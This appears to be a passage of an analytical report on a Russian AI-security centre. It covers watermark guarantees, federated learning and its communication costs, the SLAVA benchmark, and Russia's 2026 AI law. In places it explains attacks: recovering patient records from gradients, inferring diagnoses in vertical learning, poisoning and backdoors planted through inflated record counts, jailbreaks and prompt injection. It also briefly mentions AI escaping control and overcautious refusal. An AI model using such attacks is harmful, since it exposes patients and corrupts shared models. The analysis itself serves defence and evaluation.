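The paper's guarantee is weaker than its title suggests. If all 64 variants agree on a blend, then with 95 per cent confidence a further variant would agree at least 94 per cent of the time. The proof requires this to hold for all 100 blends at once, but the lower bound it gives for that probability is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. This is easy to fix, since requiring 99.95 per cent confidence for each blend would raise the joint figure to 95 per cent and lower the guaranteed agreement only to about 88 per cent. The proof's limited range is harder to fix. It covers only variants within 40 units of the original weights, and the stolen copies were 45 to 82 units away, so the case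 for the method depends on the experiments.

The centre had a small share in the work. Mikhail Pautov, who also led the work on CC-Cert, lists the centre as one of three affiliations. The other four authors list only Skoltech and the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Moscow. The grant through ISP RAS paid for part of the work. In 2025 slides, Padaryan lists protection against copying among the platform's tools but does not specify whether it uses this watermark.

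### Getting the training data back out

A model can also leak its training data. Large networks memorise some of their training examples, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct them by querying the model. An attacker may also just try to find out whether a particular record was in the training set, for instance by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has HIV.

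Padaryan lists protection against extraction of training data together with protection against copying. Neither he nor Avetisyan describes how the tool works or how much it protects. The usual methods are to add noise during training, so that no single record has much influence, or to make the model give less detailed answers. Both make the model less useful, and a buyer would need to know by how much.

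### Training without pooling the data

A safer course is to avoid collecting the data in one place. In some fields the law requires this, and Avetisyan gives medicine as the main example. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to each data holder. Each holder trains it on its own records and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

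Here wᵢ is the model from holder i, and nᵢ is the number of records that holder used. Suppose three hospitals have 8,000, 1,500 and 500 cardiograms, and after local training one weight in their models is 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10, respectively. The new shared value is (2,400 + 750 + 50) / 10,000 = 0.32. The server sends the averaged model out again, and the process repeats until the model stops improving.

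This is the horizontal case, in which the holders have the same kind of data about different people. In the vertical case they have different data about the same people, as when a hospital has a woman's medical history and a bank has her payment records. Averaging does not work in the vertical case because the local models take different inputs. Instead, each holder computes a partial result for each person, and the system combines these into one prediction. The holders must first work out which people they have in common, preferably without showing each other their full lists.

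### Why communication costs so much

A model with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes, so each hospital would have to upload 400 gigabytes over 1,000 rounds. Avetisyan writes that communication can take up to 95 per cent of training time. The problem is worse on phones, because their connections are slow and sometimes drop out.

One remedy is to compress each message. Suppose a device has to send the update (4, −1, 0.5, 3). Its squared length is 16 + 1 + 0.25 + 9 = 26.25. If the device sends only the two largest entries, the server receives (4, 0, 0, 3). The missing part has a squared length of 1.25, so the message has lost about 5 per cent. Beznosikov, Richtárik and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Methods with Compressed Communication for Solving Variational Inequalities, with Theoretical Guarantees*, call a compressor C contractive if, on average,

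‖C(z) − z‖² ≤ (1 − 1/δ) ‖z‖²

for every message z and some fixed δ of at least 1. Keeping two entries out of four never loses more than half the squared length, so δ is 2 in this example. The danger is that the small entries may never get through, and training can then fail even on simple problems. The device therefore remembers what it left out, here (0, −1, 0.5, 0), and adds it to the next update before compressing again. Another kind of compressor picks entries at random and scales them up so that the average message is correct. It needs no such memory, but each message is noisier.

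Similarity between the devices' data can further reduce communication. If 25 devices hold random samples from the same population, each device's data is representative of the whole. A server with its own data can then take useful extra training steps, known as local steps, between rounds. In simpler methods every device takes local steps, and the models diverge when the devices' data differs. In *Similarity, Compression and Local Steps*, Beznosikov and Gasnikov (2023) have only the server take these steps and add a penalty that keeps its model from moving too far. The devices then send compressed corrections, with each of the 25 sending a different twenty-fifth of the entries so that together they cover the whole update. Because their data is similar, it matters little which device sends which entry.

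Their theory depends on three quantities. L is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change, μ is the problem's minimum curvature, and δ (not the compressor's δ) measures how far any device's problem differs from the average. The table evaluates their formulas at L/μ = 10,000, δ/μ = 100 and n = 25 devices. It omits constants and a logarithmic factor that depends on the required precision, so only the ratios between its figures are meaningful.

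| Techniques | Formula | Data sent per device |
|---|---|---|
| None | L/μ | 10,000 |
| Compression | L/(√n·μ) | 2,000 |
| Compression and similarity | L/(nμ) + δ/(√n·μ) | 420 |
| Similarity and local steps | 1 + δ/μ | 101 |
| All three | 1 + δ/(√n·μ) | 21 |

The third row comes from an earlier paper by the same pair, *Compression and Data Similarity* (2022). In this example, adding local steps to that paper's method reduces the data sent by another factor of 20. But by the same formulas, the combined method needs about 525 rounds, against 101 for similarity and local steps without compression. It would be a poor choice on a network where starting each exchange takes longer than sending the data.

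### Fifteen times less, five times faster

Avetisyan wrote in 2024 that results from Alexander Gasnikov's team at the centre could cut communication by a factor of up to 15 and training time by a factor of five. He cited the 2021 paper by Beznosikov and colleagues and the 2023 paper by Beznosikov and Gasnikov. Neither paper lists ISP RAS as an affiliation. Both acknowledge a grant agreement dated 1 November 2021, one day before the ISP RAS agreement. It has the next number in the series, so the grant probably went to another centre from the same competition.

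The theorems do not yield either figure as a general result. With M devices, the 2021 method saves at most a factor of about √M, so a 15-fold saving would require at least 225 devices and very strong compression. The 2023 method can save far more, as the table shows, but its strongest results require similar data across devices, which hospitals may not have, and a bowl-shaped problem, which again excludes neural networks. Beznosikov and Gasnikov tested it on linear regression with 25 devices, using either generated data, whose similarity they controlled, or a real data set divided evenly. Their method beat its competitors "by at least several times" in the amount of data sent.

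The figures more likely come from the language-model experiment in the 2021 paper. Beznosikov and colleagues trained ALBERT-large, a Transformer, on 16 cheap machines with slow connections, and timed the exchanges with different kinds of compression. Rounding every number to 8 bits harmed training, but rounding only the large blocks of numbers did not. Since 8-bit numbers are only four times smaller than the standard 32-bit ones, a 15-fold saving would have to come from Power, the strongest compressor they tried, which slightly lowered the model's scores on later language tasks. They also combined their method with a standard optimiser, so the theorems don't strictly apply to the experiment.

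The two figures are at least compatible. If communication takes 86 per cent of training time, cutting that time by a factor of 15 makes training five times faster. On a fast network, where communication takes perhaps a fifth of the time, the same compression would save less than 20 per cent of the total.

### The cardiogram experiment

In 2024 Yandex, ISP RAS and Sechenov University, a medical university in Moscow, trained a federated model to detect atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The model uses 12-lead electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles. According to Avetisyan's slides, this was the first experiment of its kind in Russia. Researchers elsewhere had already tried the approach, for example in *Application of federated learning techniques for arrhythmia classification using 12-lead ECG signals* (2022).

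Avetisyan reports high sensitivity (the share of ill people the model flags) and high specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), but gives no figures and does not state the number of sites. Knowing only that sensitivity and specificity are high is not enough to judge a screening test. If 20 people in 1,000 have the condition, and both measures are 95 per cent, the model finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 healthy people, so almost three quarters of its alarms are false.

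The number of sites matters because two cooperative institutions are much easier to coordinate than fifty. It would also help to know how the federated model compares with one trained at a single site and one trained on pooled data. Reis Santos, Protani and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Feasibility Analysis of Federated Neural Networks for Explainable Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*. Their best federated model had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, of 77 per cent, 15 per cent better than the average model trained by one participant alone. The Russian experiment shows that the three institutions could make the method work on real medical data, but not how much they gained from it.

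### What the updates give away

Model updates can reveal patient records even when the records stay local, because the updates are computed from them. Suppose a linear model predicts w·x + b for a patient with measurements x, with error r. With squared error, the gradient is 2r·x for the weights and 2r for the constant b. A server that receives both can divide the first by the second and recover x exactly. If the gradient is (30, 0.6) for the weights and 0.5 for the constant, the patient's measurements were 60 and 1.2. Averaging over many patients and many steps makes recovery much harder, and deep networks are more complicated, but the updates still contain information about the records. Compression does not remove this information either, since the device still sends the largest entries of the update.

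Vertical learning can leak diagnoses. Suppose the hospital knows who is ill and the bank supplies a partial score for each client. With the usual error function for yes-or-no questions, the correction sent back to the bank is p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for an ill person and 0 for a healthy one. The correction is negative for every ill client and positive for every healthy one, so the bank can work out the diagnoses from the sign unless the system hides the corrections.

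A dishonest participant can also damage the model, and the server can't inspect the data behind an update. If the smallest of the three hospitals in the example claimed 50,000 cardiograms instead of 500, the shared weight would fall from 0.32 to about 0.14, close to the value that hospital wanted. The hospital could plant a backdoor in the same way. Taking the median of the three values would limit the damage, but it would also ignore an honest hospital whose patients are different.

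Avetisyan names confidentiality as one of the two main problems of federated learning, but the two papers behind his figures deal with the other, communication overhead. The institute is addressing confidentiality through a youth laboratory, which the Ministry of Science and Higher Education supports from 2024 to 2026. The laboratory studies the safe and efficient federated training of large models, with medical applications, and its plan includes privacy protection and attacks on both privacy and training quality. Studying these together makes sense because the defenses against the two kinds of attack conflict. If hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total, the server can no longer pick out one patient's measurements, but it also can't tell which hospital sent a poisoned update.

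## Language models, national values and regulation, 2024–2026

In the founding programme, attacks always targeted a model or its data. By early 2025 the centre's leaders were also worried about people using properly working models to deceive or harm others. In his January slides, Avetisyan divided trust into cybersecurity and a side he called "sociohumanitarian". The latter covers the honesty of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and the manipulation of public opinion or of an individual's mind.

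One of Avetisyan's examples is a 2024 fraud in Hong Kong, in which criminals used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) in a video conference to get an employee to transfer $25.6 million. The criminals didn't attack a model, and their generator worked as they intended, so neither adversarial training nor a trusted framework would have helped the employee. Avetisyan presents the centre's existing tools as a defence against sociohumanitarian threats too, which is fair for the one that detects bias but doubtful for most of the others. By 2 December 2026 he was saying that AI had left people unable to trust their own senses, as Moscow 24 reported in *Академик РАН Аветисян* (2026).

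The centre's turn to these subjects began with a lecture to the Academy in March 2024, which became Avetisyan's article *Artificial intelligence in the humanitarian field. Threats and opportunities* (2024). The article covers the centre's interdisciplinary projects and cites a study by Panfilova and Turdakov, who applied explanation methods to models that infer personality traits and cognitive abilities from social network data. Such models would also be useful to someone trying to manipulate people.

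In February 2025 Padaryan set out the two sides as a scheme with two columns, the first of which he split in two.

| Side of trust | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Functioning, in ordinary conditions | A sound development process, good training data, predictable quality, stability as the model ages, interpretable results |
| Functioning, under attack | Resistance to adversarial attacks and to theft of models or data; detection of backdoors and malicious code in libraries, data and models |
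| Ethical aspects | Less bias, privacy, protection against users' work getting worse because they rely on AI too much, detection of manipulation |

The last row needs different evidence from the other two. Engineers can attack a model in a laboratory, but finding out whether doctors become careless when a model advises them requires studying doctors. The scheme also has no entry for a model that escapes its operators' control. Avetisyan cites a December 2024 survey by the pollster VTsIOM in which this was the second most common reason for distrusting AI, at 26 per cent, and he commented that many of the public's fears were justified.

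### From classifying text to generating it

The centre's attack and defence tools were built for an earlier kind of AI. Their only language tasks in Avetisyan's January 2025 list are text classification and speech recognition. One defence certifies that a classifier's label will not change if some words are replaced with others, and the centre's backdoor based on word order also targets classifiers.

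These methods don't transfer easily to a chatbot. A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so it can be called robust if a harmless change of wording leaves the label unchanged. That is not a good definition for a chatbot, because the same question has many acceptable answers and a small change of wording may rightly produce a different one. Attackers also have different aims. In a jailbreak, they try to get the model to give help that its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow them.

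Avetisyan's plans for 2025–2027 include developing the analysis of large models, continuing research on protecting models, and transferring finished products to medicine and other fields. Irina Alekseevskaia, a programmer at the centre, lists her research interests as adversarial attacks, backdoors and the alignment of large language models, which is the effort to make them behave as people intend. Two projects on generated content were already under way when Avetisyan spoke, one on marking it and the other on testing what language models write about Russia.

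### Marking generated content

The institute's project with the Steklov Mathematical Institute runs from 2024 to 2026 and aims to produce watermarking methods for telling synthetic data from natural data. The researchers planned to review existing methods, study how to insert and extract a mark with access to the model's internals, and use an identifier as a backdoor, or control signal, in generation. The hidden response to this signal would presumably serve the model's owner instead of an attacker.

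In one well-known way of marking text, the generator uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before choosing each word, and favours one of them. A person who doesn't know the key will use words from the favoured half about 50 per cent of the time. The probability of at least 140 words out of 200 coming from that half by chance is about one in 100 million. For at least 14 words out of 20, it is almost 6 per cent, which is far too high to accuse someone of using a generator. Rewriting the text weakens the mark, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

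A missing watermark therefore proves very little. The Hong Kong criminals would have had no reason to use a generator that marked its output. Watermarks are more useful for honest purposes, such as keeping synthetic text out of training data. The institute has a separate system, DocMarking, which hides marks in documents so that their owner can trace a leak.

### SLAVA

The centre built SLAVA (Sociopolitical Landscape and Value Analysis; *slava* is Russian for "glory"), a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in Russian, with the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration (RANEPA). RANEPA did most of the work. *SLAVA* (Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, all from RANEPA except Alekseevskaia.

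Avetisyan's slide describes the questions as coming from official databases for state examinations, on subjects that include national security. According to the paper, more than 88 per cent came from openly available questions for the Unified State Exam, which Russians take at the end of school, and the team wrote the rest with specialists. The paper lists the subjects as history, social studies, geography and political science. Experts also rated each question's "provocativeness" from one point, for settled facts, to three, for topics on which people hold radically opposed views. The description of the public part of the data, Chetvergov's *SLAVA OpenData 2800 v1*, instead defines the same score as a question's "difficulty or importance".

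The scoring depends on the type of question:

- For a single choice, only an exact match counts.
- For multiple choices, matching and sequences, the score is the average of three tests: whether the answer matches exactly, whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the model's text, and whether the model's answer differs from it by at most one character.
- For an open question, it is the average of exact match and similarity of spelling.

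One question asks for the dates of four Soviet events, and the correct answer is 4513. A model that replies "4513" gets full marks, while "4523", which has one date wrong, gets a third. Under the published rules, "The answer is 4513" also gets only a third, and on a single-choice question the extra words would reduce a correct answer's score to zero. To limit this problem, the team tried four kinds of prompt on 300 questions and then told every model to answer as briefly as possible.

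They tested 24 models in the last quarter of 2024. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100. The last column is the official ranking, which weights every type of question equally.

| Model | Average by subject | Average by provocativeness | Overall, by question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | 58.8 | 53.5 | 52.4 |
| GigaChat Pro (Sber) | 61.0 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| YandexGPT Pro (Yandex) | 57.8 | 52.8 | 40.9 |
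| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 54.2 | 46.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 52.0 | 47.2 | 32.8 |
| Random answers | 20.0 | 17.5 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 20.5 | 16.8 | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 9.8 | 8.1 | 3.8 |

Chetvergov and colleagues highlight that Qwen, a Chinese model, scored higher overall than the Russian models on questions about Russian identity. But GigaChat Pro leads in both of the other columns, so Qwen's first place depends on how the team weighted the types of question. Filters on the Russian models may also have blocked up to 5 per cent of the questions. If GigaChat Pro had answered all of those as well as it answered the rest, its overall score would have risen to about 51, still just behind Qwen.

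Ten of the 24 models scored worse than random answers overall, and Gemma 2 27B scored a quarter as much as the smaller Gemma 2 model. Lack of knowledge about Russian history alone would not explain scores below random. The most likely explanation is that these models gave answers in the wrong format or did not run properly, and the benchmark counted these failures as wrong answers. RANEPA's next benchmark deals with this problem. In *TRUSTGEN*, Bolovtsov and Anichkov report the share of badly formatted answers separately and calculate accuracy on the others.

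SLAVA responds to a real gap. Most training text is not in Russian, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that existing Russian benchmarks had no tasks on the country's history, politics or geography. They write that when answers depend on nationality or religion, other teams either leave the question out or follow their own country's view. A Russian school or government office has good reason to want a model that can correctly state who guarantees the Russian constitution (the president) and when voters approved it (1993). Most of the questions printed in the paper are like these, and a foreign historian would accept the answers. Even the example of the highest provocativeness is only a question about which countries have imposed the most sanctions on Russia.

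The authors treat textbooks and official documents as reliable sources of fact, plan to add questions based on Russian legislation, and hope that the work will contribute to "ideological sovereignty". On a disputed question, a high score therefore means that the model agrees with the curriculum, whether or not the curriculum is right. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a test of models on Russian disinformation, uses an answer key that reflects the opposing side. One item asks whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation or one people with Russians, and the key treats "distinct" as the fact. When the researchers asked for an expert's view in Russian, Google's Gemma gave that position only 35 per cent. Answering "one people" would lose marks on this test but could gain them on one that followed Moscow's position. One key may still be better than the other, but that depends on the historical evidence for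 it, not on official approval.

A benchmark that scores only answers also does not show which topics a model avoids. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) reports that GigaChat changed the subject when asked about the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and that YandexGPT referred the researchers to the internet when asked about Hunter Biden. SLAVA treats such evasions as a technical handicap.

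Avetisyan's slide on SLAVA has the heading "censoring large models". The benchmark itself does not censor anything, so the heading must refer to a use he had in mind for the results. SLAVA is one of 14 tasks that TRUSTGEN uses to test six properties of trust, and it counts towards truthfulness, not safety. Bolovtsov and Anichkov test safety separately, with jailbreaks, requests for forbidden help, and harmless questions that an overcautious model might refuse.

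### From research to rules

In 2024 ISP RAS, the Academy of Cryptography and the National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography founded a consortium to research AI security, with support from the Ministry of Digital Development. According to Padaryan, it has four working groups. The security company Positive Technologies leads the group that drafts legal acts, and the cryptography centre leads the one on testing. Gazinformservice, another security company, is responsible for a planned registry of trusted AI solutions. ISP RAS leads the group on secure development.

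That group promised guidelines for developers, requirements for reference data sets, a list of reference tools, and a working pipeline that would test products for the registry. The institute has a great deal of influence because it helps write the requirements, helps choose the tools for meeting them, and makes such tools itself. Few other Russian organisations have the expertise, so some overlap between these roles is hard to avoid, but competitors will want to see published criteria for the list.

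In early 2025 the regulator, FSTEC, was extending the AI entries in its catalogue of security threats and adding to the 2024 national standard on secure development. The additions include new processes for managing training data and for training, retraining and testing models. The draft standard that the institute's engineers presented in May 2026 continues this work.

The institute had already set up a similar collaboration at FSTEC's initiative, a centre for the security of system software where more than 70 companies and universities look for errors in the Linux kernel and other shared code. According to Avetisyan, the main version of the kernel includes over 500 of their corrections. ISP RAS also developed its secure-development tools partly under contracts with companies such as Kaspersky Lab, which later built the trusted frameworks into a product. A consortium on AI has a harder task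 than one on Linux, because its members have no common maintainer to whom they can send corrections for a model's behaviour.

By late October 2026 a government working group had drafted a concept of trust in AI systems that draws on the consortium's work. More than half of the group came from the consortium's member organisations, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяй, но взламывай. IT-компании предложили проверять безопасность ИИ на специальных полигонах*. Under the concept, independent laboratories would test AI systems on ranges that simulate real conditions and threats, and systems that passed could receive "trusted" status. The ministry stresses that the concept is advisory and does not make testing compulsory. Until the government decides otherwise, a laboratory's conclusion will be a technical document with no special legal force.

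### The law of 2026

Russia's first law on AI, which the State Duma passed on 8 July 2026, has more force but mostly deals with other matters. A presidential council had criticised the original version, and the adopted text is a framework that works mainly through incentives, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law applies only to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, so the X-ray model that the centre attacked in 2022 would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

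The law creates two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national". Both require a Russian developer, data processing in Russia, and compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values", according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). The developer of a sovereign model must be able to reproduce its entire development and training. A national model may include foreign components under open licences if the developer controls the model's essential characteristics. This allowance matters in practice because almost all major Russian models are built on foreign ones, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026).

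The government may reserve sensitive areas, such as state information systems, for models in these categories. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that AI models must fully correspond to Russian law and traditional values, as Interfax reported in *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The law lets the government decide how to check models, and in August officials were discussing whether independent laboratories should do the checking. A benchmark like SLAVA would be an obvious candidate for these checks, though the difficulties with its answer key would remain.

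Trusted status, by contrast, does not depend on a model's origin, so a foreign model could in principle qualify and a national model could fail the security tests. As things stand, access to reserved sectors will depend on a model's origin and values, while security testing, the focus of most of the centre's work, is voluntary.

Labelling AI content is also voluntary, because legislators dropped an earlier plan to make it compulsory, as www1.ru reported in *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Owners of large models must make it possible to embed a warning in generated audio, video and images, and websites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let users label what they post. These duties, like those of developers of sovereign and national models, begin on 1 March 2027. The law does not yet set specific penalties. In late November 2026 the ministry put draft by-laws out for public comment,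 including a proposal to open state data for training models, except personal data and protected secrets, according to Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026).

### What a test can establish

The centre assumes that a laboratory can measure whether a system deserves trust. Avetisyan cites COMPL-AI, a Swiss and Bulgarian set of tests that turns the European Union's AI Act into measurable criteria. Its developers found bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo and weak resistance to attacks in Llama 2 13B Chat, among other models.

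In *On assessing trust in Artificial Intelligence systems*, Namiot and Ilyushin doubt that such measurements can be conclusive. They write that almost none of the risks has a complete assessment method, and they propose auditing what developers did about each risk. The audit is based on a European questionnaire that they adapted for Russia. Developers would get points for each countermeasure, customers could compare the totals, and developers could see from the gaps what to improve.

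They are right that testing has limits, as the history of broken defences shows. But a points-based audit has a serious weakness, which the centre's own experiments on graphs illustrate. A model with both the Jaccard defence and adversarial training would score higher on a questionnaire than a model with only one, and only a test reveals that the two interfere. The audit is better suited to matters that leave a record, such as where the training data came from and who checked it, and the draft standard on secure development already relies on such records. A certifier would do best to demand both an audit and a test, and to give the test more weight wherever one exists.

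The consortium's administrator, a foundation for secure information technology, accepts that a laboratory's findings are valid only for the tests it carried out. It believes the laboratory should be responsible for its methods and the accuracy of its conclusions, and the system's owner for the decision to use the system and the remaining risks. Experts whom Antipov cites add that a customer seeking damages from a laboratory would have to prove a breach and that it caused the loss.

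AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and interact with other programs, will strain this arrangement most, and the draft concept gives them special attention. Laboratories would check what an agent has permission to do, whether an outsider can change its instructions, and whether its owner can undo its actions. The last check is sensible because it does not require predicting every attack. Damage from a successful prompt injection takes an afternoon to repair if the agent can only edit files that have backups, but it may be permanent if the agent can send money or email confidential records.
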